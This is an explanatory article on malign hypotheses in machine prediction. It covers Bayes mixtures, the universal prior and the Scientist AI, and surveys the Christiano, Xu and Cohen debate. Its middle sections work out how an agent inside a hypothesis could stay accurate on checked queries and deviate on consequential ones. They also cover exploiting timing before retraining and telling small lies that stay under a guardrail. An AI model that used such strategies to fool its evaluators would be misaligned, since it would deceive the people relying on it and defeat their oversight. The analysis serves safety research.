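# Situational awareness and malign hypotheses: when an agent inside a predictor's hypothesis can mislead it

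## How a predictor weighs hypotheses, and why some contain agents

In the theory of machine prediction, a malign hypothesis is a candidate explanation of some data that contains an agent that chooses its behaviour to influence whoever treats that behaviour as a forecast. The agent has worked out that its behaviour serves as a prediction, and it has some idea of who relies on the prediction and for what. This knowledge is usually called situational awareness. The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised the possibility of malign hypotheses in 2016, for an idealised predictor that nobody can build. The question has since become more practical because researchers now propose to build AI systems that approximate the same kind of reasoning.

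How an agent could get into a forecast at all is easiest to see from the way such a predictor makes one.

### Weighing hypotheses

A predictor, in this sense, is a system that answers questions with probabilities. It does not settle on one explanation of the data. It keeps many, each of them a hypothesis precise enough to assign a probability to whatever observation might come next, and each carries a weight. The weight before any data is the prior. The probability that a hypothesis gave to the data that then arrived is its likelihood. Multiply the two, rescale so that all the weights sum to one, and the result is the posterior, the weight of the hypothesis after the data. For a hypothesis $H_i$ and data $x$, this is Bayes' rule:

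$$P(H_i \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(x \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}$$

To answer a new question, the predictor takes the answer that follows from each hypothesis and averages them by posterior weight:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_i P(H_i \mid x)\,P(y \mid H_i, x)$$

Statisticians call the weighted average a Bayes mixture. The prediction largely follows the hypothesis that holds most of the weight, and a hypothesis with a tiny weight barely changes it, even if that hypothesis gives an outcome a probability of 1.

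A common way to set the priors is to favour simple hypotheses, measuring simplicity by length of description. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) illustrates this with two numbers of a thousand digits each. If the digits are random, the only full description is the number itself, but "one thousand 9s in a row" describes the other number completely. To apply this idea, we write each hypothesis as a string of bits in some fixed language and give a hypothesis of $\ell$ bits the prior weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight.

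Suppose a company reports each quarter whether its profit met the target, and firms like it actually meet their targets about half the time. One hypothesis is that the books are honest and the report matches the result. Another is that the accountant who prepares the reports would lose his bonus over a bad quarter, so he writes "met" whatever the result. The second hypothesis is longer because it has to describe the accountant and what he wants. Suppose it takes 13 bits and the first takes 10. (Real hypotheses would be far longer, but only the difference in length affects the odds.) The priors are then $2^{-13}$ and $2^{-10}$, so the prior odds are eight to one in favor of honest books.

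Every report that comes in reads "met". Each had a probability of one half if the books were honest and was certain if the accountant was dishonest, so each report halves the odds in favour of honesty.

| Reports so far, all "met" | Weight of honest books | Weight of dishonest accountant | Probability that the next report reads "met" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
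| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

After five quarters, the longer hypothesis has four times the weight of the shorter one. Including the accountant made it three bits longer, and the first three reports offset that penalty. If a sixth report read "missed", the longer hypothesis would drop to zero weight, because it ruled that report out. A version in which the accountant occasionally admits to a bad quarter would lose weight but survive.

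In the general case too, data gradually outweigh the prior, and the predictor's total expected error is bounded. If the true hypothesis is in the mixture with prior weight $w$, and each error is measured as the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, then the expected errors over an endless run of observations add up to at most $\ln(1/w)$. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives this result and its conditions. With length-based priors, the bound is about 0.69 per bit, so a true hypothesis of 1,000 bits allows a total of roughly 693, however long the run. This is a strong guarantee, but it limits only the total and not which questions the errors fall on, so a predictor can be badly wrong about one important question and still stay well within the bound.

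Two hypotheses make a toy. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over all computer programs, now called the universal prior or Solomonoff prior. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives it in this form:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x^*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is a universal computer, one able to run any program, and the sum covers every program $p$ whose output begins with the string $x$. The probability that a given bit comes next is $M$ of the string with that bit added, divided by $M(x)$. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) proves that this formula and a weighted average of hypotheses yield exactly the same class of priors. No computer can calculate $M$ exactly, though one can approximate it ever more closely. The choice of programming language can change any program's weight by a constant and possibly large factor. Running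 time does not affect a program's weight, so a short program that simulates a whole universe to find out what one person types next may rank as simple, as Mark Xu observes in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The essay argues that agents inside such programs would corrupt the prior's predictions.

### Why explanations of human data contain agents

The accountant hypothesis gained weight because a man with a motive explains the reports better than honest books do, not because Bayes' rule favours agents as such. He could also explain other events, such as why the firm changed auditors in the spring or why the finance director was vague when analysts asked about the write-offs. A hypothesis without him needs a separate rule for each of these, which makes it longer than one that describes once what he wants and knows. The same applies to trade, where a seller's opening price depends on what she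 thinks the buyer will pay, and to politics, where a minister may deny a plan until the morning he announces it.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) set out this reasoning for written text. People's beliefs and desires lead them to form an intention to communicate something, and that intention produces an utterance. The training data contains only the utterances, but a model can better predict the next one by inferring the beliefs, desires and intention behind the last. In his example, a text begins by announcing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a language model must infer something about what else a person with that belief would believe.

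Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles, each with ten propositions and a single author, and trained a small language model on them without author labels. A linear readout of the model's internal state partway through a new article identified the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy. When he set the model's starting state to the average for first-type authors, it produced that type's propositions 89 per cent of the time.

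The set-up made this easy because the author's type was nearly the only thing worth inferring, and Andreas grants that the real language models of 2022 did it much less cleanly. Still, the model learned to represent authors just from being trained to predict text. It did not become one of those authors itself. Its articles contradicted one another, and Andreas concludes that the model as a whole was not an agent with anything to communicate.

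Cognitive scientists carry out the same kind of inference explicitly. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), each hypothesis is a possible mental state, a combination of goals, beliefs and plans. The method assigns each one a posterior probability according to how well it explains a series of observed actions. The calculation is the same as in the accountant example, but these hypotheses describe the agent in more detail.

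An agent-containing hypothesis models at least one being that chooses actions to pursue goals. When the data come from people, most hypotheses that predict well probably contain agents, so banning agents from hypotheses would throw out most of the good predictions.

### Predicting a lie honestly

A predictor need not become unreliable when its leading hypothesis contains a liar. After five reports of "met", the probability that the sixth will read "met" is 0.9. The predictor can also be asked whether the company truly met its target in the fifth quarter. It certainly did if the books are honest, and the probability is 0.5 if the accountant is dishonest, so the mixture gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Both answers are honest, since 0.9 is a forecast of what the accountant will write and 0.6 is an estimate of what happened, allowing for the chance that he lied.

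All of this depends on distinguishing "someone wrote X" from "X is true". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) builds its proposal around this distinction. A sentence in the data is solid evidence that someone wrote it, but the predictor has to weigh the possible causes of its appearing there, including its truth and the writer's intentions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how a later version of the design represents the distinction. Most sources enter the data as records of the form "source S asserted X", with author and date attached, while direct measurements, proofs and executed computations may enter as plain facts. Hypotheses about the world are also written as plain facts, so a user can ask whether a claim is true and not only whether someone made it.

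The same paper defines an honest predictor as "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". Its answers are determined by the prior, the range of hypotheses and the data, not by any preference about what those answers will cause. Such a predictor can still be wrong if the prior is bad or there is little data. It can also model planning and deception in others without having goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues assume that the separation of claims from facts will hold up in fields where direct measurements are scarce, but experiments have not yet confirmed this.

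### The Scientist AI

The problem of malign hypotheses arises in the Scientist AI, a design that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 as an alternative to AI systems that pursue goals. It has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the data, favouring those with a high posterior, and the prior of a theory falls exponentially with its length. An inference machine takes a query, made up of a question with its context and a candidate answer, and returns the probability of that answer, averaged over the theories. Computing this average exactly is infeasible, so a neural network approximates it, and more computing power should bring the approximation closer to the one correct value. The machine keeps no memory between queries, so the same query always gets the same probability.

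The Scientist AI's designers describe it as having "no built-in situational awareness" and no persistent goals. That description doesn't cover the people and other agents inside the machine's theories, and the 2025 paper considers the worry that some theories might fit the data while carrying hidden goals. Part of the reply is that ten extra bits of instructions for an agent cut a theory's prior by a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024, and an elaborate agent would need many more bits. Bengio and colleagues add that the threat needs more research.

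The arithmetic is right for an agent who contributes nothing to the predictions. But the accountant's three bits improved the forecasts, and by the third report that improvement had made up for the added length. With human data, the leading hypotheses already contain agents because those agents improve the predictions. The length penalty can therefore apply only to the extra description needed to turn one of them against the people who use the predictor, and the size of the penalty depends on the length of that description.

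The accountant is not yet that kind of threat. He deceives the shareholders and the tax office, but he doesn't know that a predictor is modelling him, so he cannot set out to mislead the people who consult it. What else would have to be true of him for his hypothesis to be malign?

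## What an agent inside a hypothesis must know to mislead the predictor

A predictor can correctly forecast the dishonest accountant's reports even though the reports are lies. The accountant might find out that a fund was forecasting his reports and change them to sway the fund, and the predictor could still forecast the changed reports correctly. A malign hypothesis, however, gives a wrong forecast on the query that matters, because the agent inside it chose a false answer, called a deviation, for its effect on the user.

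An agent can aim a deviation, and keep its influence long enough to use it, only if six things are true:

1. The hypothesis contains the agent, and the agent's choices affect the prediction.
2. The agent infers that someone is using its behaviour as a prediction.
3. It knows which parts of its behaviour count as the prediction.
4. It knows what the users will do with each possible answer.
5. It cares which of those things they do.
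6. It can tell consequential queries, whose answers people will act on, from checked queries, whose true answers the predictor later uses to reweigh its hypotheses.

The agent's existence and preferences are part of its description. The agent has to know the other four items, which together make up its situational awareness. A defence that withholds information can work only on those four.

Knowing which behaviour counts is harder than it sounds. A hypothesis that models a whole world also needs a rule for picking the prediction out of that world, known as its output channel. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* imagines a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, outputs 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. People who wanted to influence that program would have to move iron to or from the Moon, and nothing else they did would make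 any difference. (The program is complicated, so it would carry very little weight.)

An agent that knows its output channel but not the predictor's users has no basis for choosing between answers. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a set-up in which people give a predictor a string of bits from a sensor and ask for the next ones. A person in a sealed room will produce those next bits after thinking for a year, so the prediction gives the users that person's conclusions early, and they act on it. To exploit this, an agent would need to know that the bits stand for someone's conclusions, how the users will decode them, and which conclusions would lead the users to do what it wants.

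If many hypotheses contain agents who want different things from the same decision, their attempts to skew the prediction may cancel out. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* responds that a hypothesis's weight falls exponentially with its length, so one simple world may hold most of the influence over a given decision. It adds that the agents in other worlds may not care about that decision.

### The accountant and a better-informed colleague

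Suppose a pension fund uses the predictor to decide whether to buy the accountant's company. The fund first asks about past quarters and checks the answers against the published reports. It then asks whether the company will still be able to pay its debts in five years. One of the predictor's hypotheses contains a second accountant, who wants the sale to go through, and the hypothesis takes its answers from what he writes.

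| Condition | Dishonest accountant | Informed accountant |
|---|---|---|
| His choices affect the prediction | Yes | Yes |
| He infers that someone uses his behaviour as a prediction | No | Yes |
| He knows which behaviour counts | No | Yes, what he writes in answer to a query |
| He knows what the users will do | No | Yes, the fund will buy if the company looks safe |
| He cares about the result | No, he has never heard of the fund | Yes, he wants the sale |
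| He can tell consequential queries from checked ones | No | Yes, the fund checks past quarters and acts on the five-year forecast |

The dishonest accountant lacks the first piece of knowledge, and he lacks the rest for the same reason. Yet he has most of the equivalent knowledge about his shareholders. He knows that they read his reports and what they do after a bad quarter, and he may know which quarters the auditors will look at. He is a competent deceiver, but he is deceiving his shareholders rather than the predictor. A hypothesis that contains him might therefore need only a little more description to become malign.

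The informed accountant writes exactly what the real one wrote for every past quarter, so his hypothesis loses no weight when the fund checks. Suppose it ends up with a weight of 0.8. His honest estimate on the five-year question would be 0.3, the same as the other hypotheses give, but he answers 0.95. The predictor reports 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.82, so the fund buys and doesn't learn the truth until five years later, when the money has gone.

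A man who exists only in a hypothesis can still mislead the real fund, even though nothing the fund does can benefit him. The hypothesis computes his answer from what he wants and believes.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that the switch from accuracy to deceit need not make the hypothesis longer, because the program doesn't have to specify it. An explicit instruction to "predict well, then lie" would be longer than "predict well", but the agents work out for themselves that they must predict well to gain influence, and they choose when to use that influence.

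A hypothesis can be shorter if it contains an agent who recognises consequential queries on sight. Suppose 50 of 1,000 queries are consequential, scattered at random. There are about $10^{85}$ ways to choose 50 items from 1,000, so a hypothesis that listed the right ones by number would need about 282 extra bits. A hypothesis with such an agent can omit the list, but it still needs whatever description enables him to recognise the queries. That description adds no length only if he can work it out from what the hypothesis already contains or from what the predictor gives it.

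### Whether the agents could know enough

A commenter on X4vier's LessWrong post *Weak arguments against the universal prior being malign* (2018) granted that the universal prior might include programs whose inhabitants output the real data correctly for a while and then switch to something else. But the commenter found it implausible that these inhabitants "know what they're doing".

A program in the universal prior takes no input, and the predictor keeps it as long as its output has matched the data. On the commenter's view, the surviving reasoners are just those who correctly guessed which universe to simulate, which random seed to use (the number that fixes all the chance events in the simulation), and which cell to write the output to. They had no observations to reason from, not even about which outcomes to want, so their intelligence had nothing to do with their success. The commenter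 contrasted them with a program that learns to recognise pictures of cats, which can be shorter than one with the skill written into it because it gets the missing information from the data. Reasoners with no data can't shorten the program this way, and describing their world makes it longer.

The reply was that any program in the prior has to make the same guesses. If the reasoners picked a program at random and ran it, they would do as well as the universal prior, ignoring the computation required, although they would control only a small share of the total weight. They can do better by guessing again until they find a world where someone relies on such a predictor and a great deal depends on the result. Suppose, for illustration, that reasoners control a thousandth of the weight and one situation in a million is worth influencing. By concentrating on those situations, they could multiply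 their weight there by up to a million, giving them up to a thousand times the weight of everything else.

The commenter accepted that reasoning could help in this way, but distinguished two versions of the claim. In the weak version, the reasoners only skip worlds that could never support intelligent life. In the strong version, they work out which random seeds lead to people who build a predictor and give it a lot of control. The commenter compared this to the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program ever stops, which no algorithm can solve in general. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that no computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, so a being inside a program cannot simulate anyone who uses the exact prior. This matters less for a predictor that somebody actually builds, because it would use an approximation, which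 a program can in principle simulate.

The exchange makes it plausible that agents could know in general terms that predictors exist and that some of them matter. It gives much less reason to think they could identify one pension fund and the query that decides a purchase. But the doubt was about programs that receive no input. The commenter accepted from the start that if programs receive our observations and predict what comes next, a reasoner among them could model the world and compete with programs that contain no reasoners. The Scientist AI seems closer to this second case because each query comes with its context.

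### Why malign agents are not enough by themselves

Even if the agents know all this, their hypothesis must keep its weight as data come in, and the bound on total error means the predictor eventually becomes accurate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states this guarantee for the universal prior when the data come from a computable distribution, one that a program can calculate.

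The LessWrong user johnswentworth relied on this guarantee when reviewing Xu's essay for the site's *2020 Review*, a look back at that year's posts. The reviewer argued that, in the limit of large data, no computable method predicts better than the universal prior in any computable world, so an agent that uses its answers for influence will eventually lose that influence. The remedy would be to give the predictor enough data before asking it for anything, although nobody can calculate how much is enough. Malign agents would therefore not be able to take over merely by being in the hypothesis space.

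The reviewer also pointed out that the guarantee doesn't cover a world that contains the predictor or reacts to its forecasts, because such a world is not computable either. For instance, a forecast might bring about the event it predicts, or someone could run a copy of the predictor, see what it expects next, and arrange for the opposite. The second example is a diagonal argument, which constructs a case to defeat a given method. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) uses a generalised version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument to conclude that no prior is universal in an absolute sense and that every prior expresses assumptions about the world. The reviewer concluded that malignity depends on outside conditions such as feedback loops, and expected it to disappear once theorists had a good account of predictors that are part of the world they predict.

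A reply to the review gave two conditions that don't require such a loop. The predictor must get no feedback on some important decisions, and some malign agents must be able to recognise those decisions. Those agents can then be accurate everywhere else and deviate only on those decisions. The reply's writer agreed that malignity would not matter if the predictor got feedback on every important decision, with time to recover from a catastrophe. He or she also thought the problem unlikely to be very important in practice, because a predictor that finds and runs hypotheses much cleverer than itself is using its computing power poorly.

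Johnswentworth thought the reply came closer to the central issue than the review had, and restated the point in terms of training data. For every class of question that some agent in the hypothesis space can recognise, the people training the predictor need to know the right answers and include examples in the data. If they cannot do this for a class, the guarantee does not cover it. The pension fund cannot do this for the five-year forecast, and the people outside the sealed room cannot do it for a year.

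### What a badly timed lie costs

Bayes' rule puts a price on failing to recognise the occasion. The figures that follow are illustrative arithmetic and not published results.

Let an agent deviate on a fraction $a$ of checked queries and a fraction $b$ of consequential ones. Suppose that each deviation gives the true answer a probability of 0.01, while an honest rival hypothesis gives it nearly 1. When the truth arrives, the odds of the agent's hypothesis against its rival fall by a factor of 100. That equals $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits, the same penalty as making the hypothesis 6.64 bits longer. Over $n$ checked queries the total is

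$$\text{cost} \approx 6.64\,a\,n \text{ bits.}$$

| Fraction $a$ of checked queries with a deviation | Deviations in 100 checked queries | Cost in bits | Odds fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 6.6 | $10^2$ |
| 0.1 | 10 | 66 | $10^{20}$ |
| 0.5 | 50 | 332 | $10^{100}$ |

An agent that cannot tell the two kinds of query apart has $a = b$. If it wants to deviate on half the consequential queries, it must also deviate on half the checked ones, and it loses about 332 bits over 100 of those, more than any plausible head start could offset. An agent that can tell them apart sets $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ and loses no bits.

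A hypothesis that starts with a 20-bit lead could deviate on three checked queries without falling behind. The agent could also toss a coin before each answer to decide whether to deviate. The hypothesis as a whole would then give the truth a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505. This would reduce the loss to about one bit per checked query, or 99 bits for a hundred, but the truth would also get a probability of 0.505 on a consequential query, which is far less misleading than 0.01.

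### How well the agent must tell queries apart

Most agents would fall somewhere between knowing nothing about the occasion and knowing everything. Let $x$ stand for everything the agent can observe about a query, including its wording, its date and any context. Checked queries produce each $x$ with probability $P_{\text{chk}}(x)$, and consequential queries produce it with probability $P_{\text{con}}(x)$. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set $S$ of observations:

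$$d_{TV} = \max_S \,\bigl|P_{\text{con}}(S) - P_{\text{chk}}(S)\bigr| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \bigl|P_{\text{con}}(x) - P_{\text{chk}}(x)\bigr|$$

The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ is 0 if the two kinds of query look exactly alike and 1 if they never overlap. If both kinds are equally common, the best possible guesser identifies a query's kind correctly with probability $(1 + d_{TV})/2$, so a distance of 0.5 allows 75 per cent accuracy.

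Now let $\delta(x)$ be the probability that the agent deviates when it sees $x$. Averaging $\delta$ over checked queries gives $a$, and averaging it over consequential queries gives $b$, so

$$b - a = \sum_x \delta(x)\,\bigl[P_{\text{con}}(x) - P_{\text{chk}}(x)\bigr] \le d_{TV}.$$

The agent reaches the limit by deviating exactly when $x$ is more likely to come from a consequential query than from a checked one. A cleverer agent with the same observations could not do better. At a distance of 0.05, an agent that deviates on half the consequential queries must deviate on at least 45 per cent of the checked ones, and so loses about 299 bits per hundred checked queries. To lose no bits, it must never deviate on a checked query, and it can then deviate on at most 5 per cent of the consequential ones.

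How much an agent loses by deviating depends on more than the distance. If the only clue is the word "acquisition", which appears in 80 per cent of consequential queries and 30 per cent of checked ones, the distance is 0.5, but an agent that deviates whenever it sees the word loses about 199 bits per hundred checked queries. If the word appeared in 20 per cent of consequential queries and never in a checked one, the distance would be only 0.2, yet the agent could deviate on a fifth of the consequential queries without losing any bits. A rare clue that never appears in checked queries is therefore more useful to the agent than a common one that does. Closing the gap would require looking specifically for such clues, or adding decoy queries that contain them.

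Timing alone can give an agent an opportunity to mislead the predictor. The Scientist AI trains on a fixed dataset. To keep training from rewarding influence over the world, Bengio and colleagues do not let the results of its deployed answers feed back into the current training run. Those results can enter the data only in a later run, if at all. As a side effect, a hypothesis cannot lose weight for a deployed answer until the next run, so an agent that can tell deployment from training data knows when it can deviate without an immediate penalty.

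How much harm a given $b$ allows depends on how many deviations the harm requires. For the fund, one was enough. Bengio and colleagues limit their safety argument to harms that require either many coordinated deviations or very large ones. In their design, a guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it is too likely to cause harm, so a harmful plan may need a long series of false assurances that are consistent with each other. An agent that recognises each consequential query with probability 0.2, independently of the others, would recognise all ten out of ten about once in ten million attempts, so even a moderately small distance is a strong defence against plans of this kind.

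An agent has less need to recognise the right occasion to lie if its lies are small. Suppose the guardrail blocks anything with more than a 10 per cent chance of harm, and the agent reports 5 per cent when the right figure is 20. Its hypothesis loses about 0.2 bits on average for each checked query, compared with 6.64 for the blatant lie. Lying this way on 100 checked queries would lose about 20 bits, which might not be enough to rule out a hypothesis with a high prior. The agent could then mislead the predictor without recognising the occasion.

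Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce such a coordinated pattern by accident, because only a tiny fraction of possible predictors at any given level of error would show it. They apply this argument even to a posterior that explains the data through a hidden strategic actor. The argument is persuasive for errors that arise independently, but less so for an informed agent, because one goal can generate the whole pattern, and a length-based prior penalizes the length of the goal's description rather than the number of answers it coordinates. The argument also treats the Bayesian posterior as the target of training. If a predictor matches that posterior exactly, its safety depends on the separate condition that the posterior is safe enough to deploy behind the guardrail. That condition could fail even if training worked perfectly, if the informed accountant held most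 of the posterior weight and also wrote the harm estimates.

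## Agents that infer their situation by reasoning alone

The informed accountant knew about the pension fund only by assumption. In *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the 2016 blog post that started the debate, Paul Christiano described agents who could acquire such knowledge by themselves. Nobody shows them a query or tells them that a predictor exists. They live in a universe that a short program simulates, and they have a very long time to think. They infer from the laws of their own physics that someone may be using their behaviour as a forecast.

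### From a short program to a false forecast

Suppose we want to predict what a person will type next. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* lists four programs that could do it. One simulates the person and her surroundings, another simulates the whole Earth, and a third simulates the universe from the beginning. The fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, and it outputs what the person types in their simulation.

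The fourth program is very roundabout, but a roundabout program can still be the shortest. Xu illustrates this with an invented version of Python in which the programmer must type every letter of a command ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in it is to type the one command that runs ordinary Python, repeating each letter ten times, and then write the rest in ordinary Python. If the invented language had a safety feature that Python lacks, nearly all of its shortest programs would bypass it. In the universal prior, a simple universe with intelligent inhabitants might offer the same kind of shortcut.

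Christiano later retold the argument as a story from the inhabitants' side. A civilisation spreads through its universe, completes its physics, and finds that a Turing machine with only 22 states could run the whole thing. (A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on tapes by following a fixed table of rules.) To the inhabitants, Turing machines are nothing profound. From simulating vast numbers of other civilisations, they know them as a device that perhaps one civilisation in a million uses to define a universal prior. The match with their own physics is therefore a clue that they exist inside somebody's reasoning about such a prior. The clue isn't decisive, but they care about what happens in other universes and can spare a tiny part of their resources. They then proceed as follows:

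1. They study which civilisations rely on a version of the prior that gives the inhabitants' universe a high weight, and what those civilisations use it to decide.
2. They work out the ways in which a program could turn part of their universe into output, and pick the ones they can control cheaply.
3. They pick a data stream that someone will give to a predictor, such as the readings of one camera on Earth. They pick at random, but favour streams that lead to decisions they care about.
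4. They write out that stream accurately until an important prediction comes up, and then write whatever they want the user to believe.

The inhabitants never learn whether any of this works, because only the predictor receives the camera's real readings. As with the earlier reasoners, the data rule out every hypothesis except those whose inhabitants guessed the right stream and output channel. These inhabitants seem well informed about the user, but their knowledge came from general reasoning about which predictors exist and a lucky guess.

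No real machine could run all these programs. Christiano had in mind a system that reasons about the universal prior in the abstract and thinks about the inhabitants without simulating them in full. Their choices affect the forecast only if the system can tell what they would choose. Christiano expected many people to disagree with him mainly on this point. He thought the argument was strongest if the system simulated the early history of such civilisations to check whether they commit to the plan.

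### Counting the bits

Whether the inhabitants control the forecast depends on how long their program is compared with an honest one. An honest program for the camera's readings has to contain the laws of physics, the starting conditions of the universe, and instructions for finding the camera and reading its data:

$$L_{\text{honest}} = L(\text{physics}) + L(\text{start}) + L(\text{camera})$$

The other program contains the inhabitants' own physics and starting conditions and a rule for reading their output channel. Suppose that a share $m$ of such civilisations try to influence predictors, and that each picks at random among $N$ data streams. Only the fraction $m/N$ of the weight then goes to civilisations that chose this camera, which has the same effect as making the program longer:

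$$L_{\text{inhabitants}} = L(\text{physics}') + L(\text{start}') + L(\text{channel}) + \log_2 N + \log_2 \frac{1}{m}$$

If the two universes are about equally simple, the inhabitants win whenever the camera instructions are longer than the last three terms together.

The camera instructions are probably very long. The camera's data might be stored as the magnetisation of a small patch of a hard drive on a moving planet, and nobody designed that patch to be easy to find from the laws of physics. The inhabitants can choose any location and any code, so they look for ones that a short rule would pick out. Christiano suggested that they could use the highest-energy events in their universe or arrange star-sized clumps of matter into a pattern, and they could use many channels at once. They still have to find the camera to copy its data, but they do so in their own simulation of our world. This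 takes them an enormous amount of computing but doesn't make the program any longer.

A simple rule for reading a universe might start at the first moment, long before anyone is alive to control the output. Xu reports Christiano's answer that honest programs have the same problem, since a rule that starts at the first moment misses the camera too. Either kind of program can specify a late start in few bits by using a large number with a short description. It can also start reading only after a pattern appears that would almost never occur by chance, so the inhabitants can take as long as they want to prepare.

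The largest gain comes from concentrating, as before, on the situations that matter to the inhabitants. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that strongly favours a given civilisation, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Together these figures imply a gain of $10^9$ to $10^{12}$ times, or about 30 to 40 bits.

Xu's example of a universe is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. He allows 6 bytes for the rules, 8 for an eight-by-eight starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a way of reading the output. That makes 16 bytes, and he considers 10 to 1,000 a reasonable range. He compares this with the roughly one million bytes of observations that would accompany any important decision. This makes it believable that an inhabited universe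 takes up only a small part of a program's length. It doesn't establish that the rest of the program is shorter than the honest one, and nobody knows whether a starting pattern that small could lead to intelligent life.

A calculation by Wei Dai avoids comparing different kinds of physics. Cole Wyeth, who had been sceptical of Christiano's argument, quotes it in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). A planet called Predictoria uses the universal prior. Another civilisation, Adversaria, has the same laws of physics but different starting conditions, and it builds a trillion full-scale copies of Predictoria, each with hidden machinery for interfering at crucial moments. Specifying one of these copies takes about as many bits as specifying the original, because both descriptions start from the same physics and then point to a planet. Together the copies have about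 a trillion times the original's weight, an advantage of 40 bits. Predictoria should therefore expect its physics to break down at any moment. (The calculation assumes that civilisations like Adversaria aren't much rarer than ones like Predictoria.)

Wyeth replies that a full description of such a copy must also specify when the interference happens. Fewer than $2^n$ moments have descriptions shorter than $n$ bits, so moments that are easy to specify become rare as time passes. Predictoria should eventually learn that it isn't in a copy of this kind. But that could take many years, because the number of bits needed to specify a moment grows slowly. Picking out one moment in a thousand takes about 10 bits, and one in a billion takes about 30.

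### Cohen's objection

Michael Cohen, who later co-wrote the Scientist AI proposal, denied that malign programs make up most of the universal prior. He pictured a Turing machine with separate tapes. The inhabitants live on the work tapes, where the machine does its calculations, and the forecast appears on an output tape. The machine can write to the output tape but never read it, so nothing there can affect the work tapes or give the inhabitants evidence about it. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally likely machine writes a 0, so the inhabitants can't know which of their actions would produce a 1, however clever they are.

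Christiano agreed that the inhabitants can't know, but he thought it made little difference. The machine that swaps 0 and 1 halves the weight of both the inhabitants' program and the honest camera program. The inhabitants also write the camera's entire record followed by a 1, rather than just a single digit. If the machine swaps the digits, the output is wrong from the first reading, so the data rule out that program and it never predicts a 0 after the correct record.

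Cohen then argued from information theory that if the inhabitants have no evidence about the output channel, no amount of intelligence can make their guesses better than the true odds. Christiano accepted this limit too, but replied that the inhabitants only need to do better than the camera, whose builder wasn't trying to reach any output channel. If the inhabitants choose the most likely channel they can control, they should beat a device whose position is arbitrary. This seems right, and it answers the objection about the output tape unless the camera is easier to specify than anything the inhabitants could build.

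Cohen's doubts about motive are harder to dismiss. Christiano had suggested that a civilisation could save effort by attempting the plan with a probability of 1 per cent, which would reduce its weight by about 7 bits. Cohen objected that sensible agents don't act this way. If someone thinks a $100 pair of shoes is too expensive, buying them with a 1 per cent chance is no better, because her chance of getting the shoes falls too. Christiano replied that influence isn't proportional to weight. If the inhabitants have 1,000 times the weight of the honest program, they hold 99.9 per cent of the posterior, and if they attempt the plan half as often, they still hold 99.8 per cent for half the expected effort. His reply assumes that they start with a large lead and have few rivals.

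Inhabitants who believe that someone is simulating them only while their output stays accurate would regard a deviation as suicide. Cohen thought that 31 out of 32 civilisations that tried to control their output would be trying to survive. Christiano considered their fear bad metaphysics, because in his version nobody is running the program and so nobody can switch it off.

Cohen's strongest point was that the useful part of the plan doesn't need any inhabitants. The inhabitants get much of their advantage by concentrating on data streams that matter to decision-makers. A program could get the same advantage by searching possible worlds for such streams and outputting them in proportion to their weight, and it would contain no agent that could deviate later. Cohen estimated how many bits each route needs beyond what even the most trivial program requires. His ranges are 50 per cent intervals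 for what he would estimate after an hour's thought.

| What the program has to include | Cohen's estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with goals emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not yet begun | 18 | 10–30 |
| The agents guess correctly about an output they can control | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to output streams that matter to decision-makers | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deviate later | 5 | 1–12 |
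| **Total with agents** | **96** | |
| **Direct program without agents** | **30** | 18–100 |

On these figures the direct program is 66 bits shorter and has nearly $10^{20}$ times the weight, so the forecasts remain honest. Christiano replied that a program could also search possible worlds for messages that civilisations have left for a program to find, which would replace the first three rows with something much shorter. He thought such messages would be easier to specify than "a prediction worth influencing". Cohen agreed that this would save many bits, and tentatively put the two searches within 8 to 15 bits of each other. The last two rows add up to 20 bits, which assumes that one civilisation in a million tries to deceive a predictor. Christiano found that surprisingly low but not indefensible.

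The two men's debate began with a claim that the inhabitants could not succeed even in principle. By the end, they disagreed over perhaps a few dozen bits, which neither could measure. That is progress, but every 10 bits changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000, so these estimates can't yet support a confident answer either way.

### Whether there is anyone to influence

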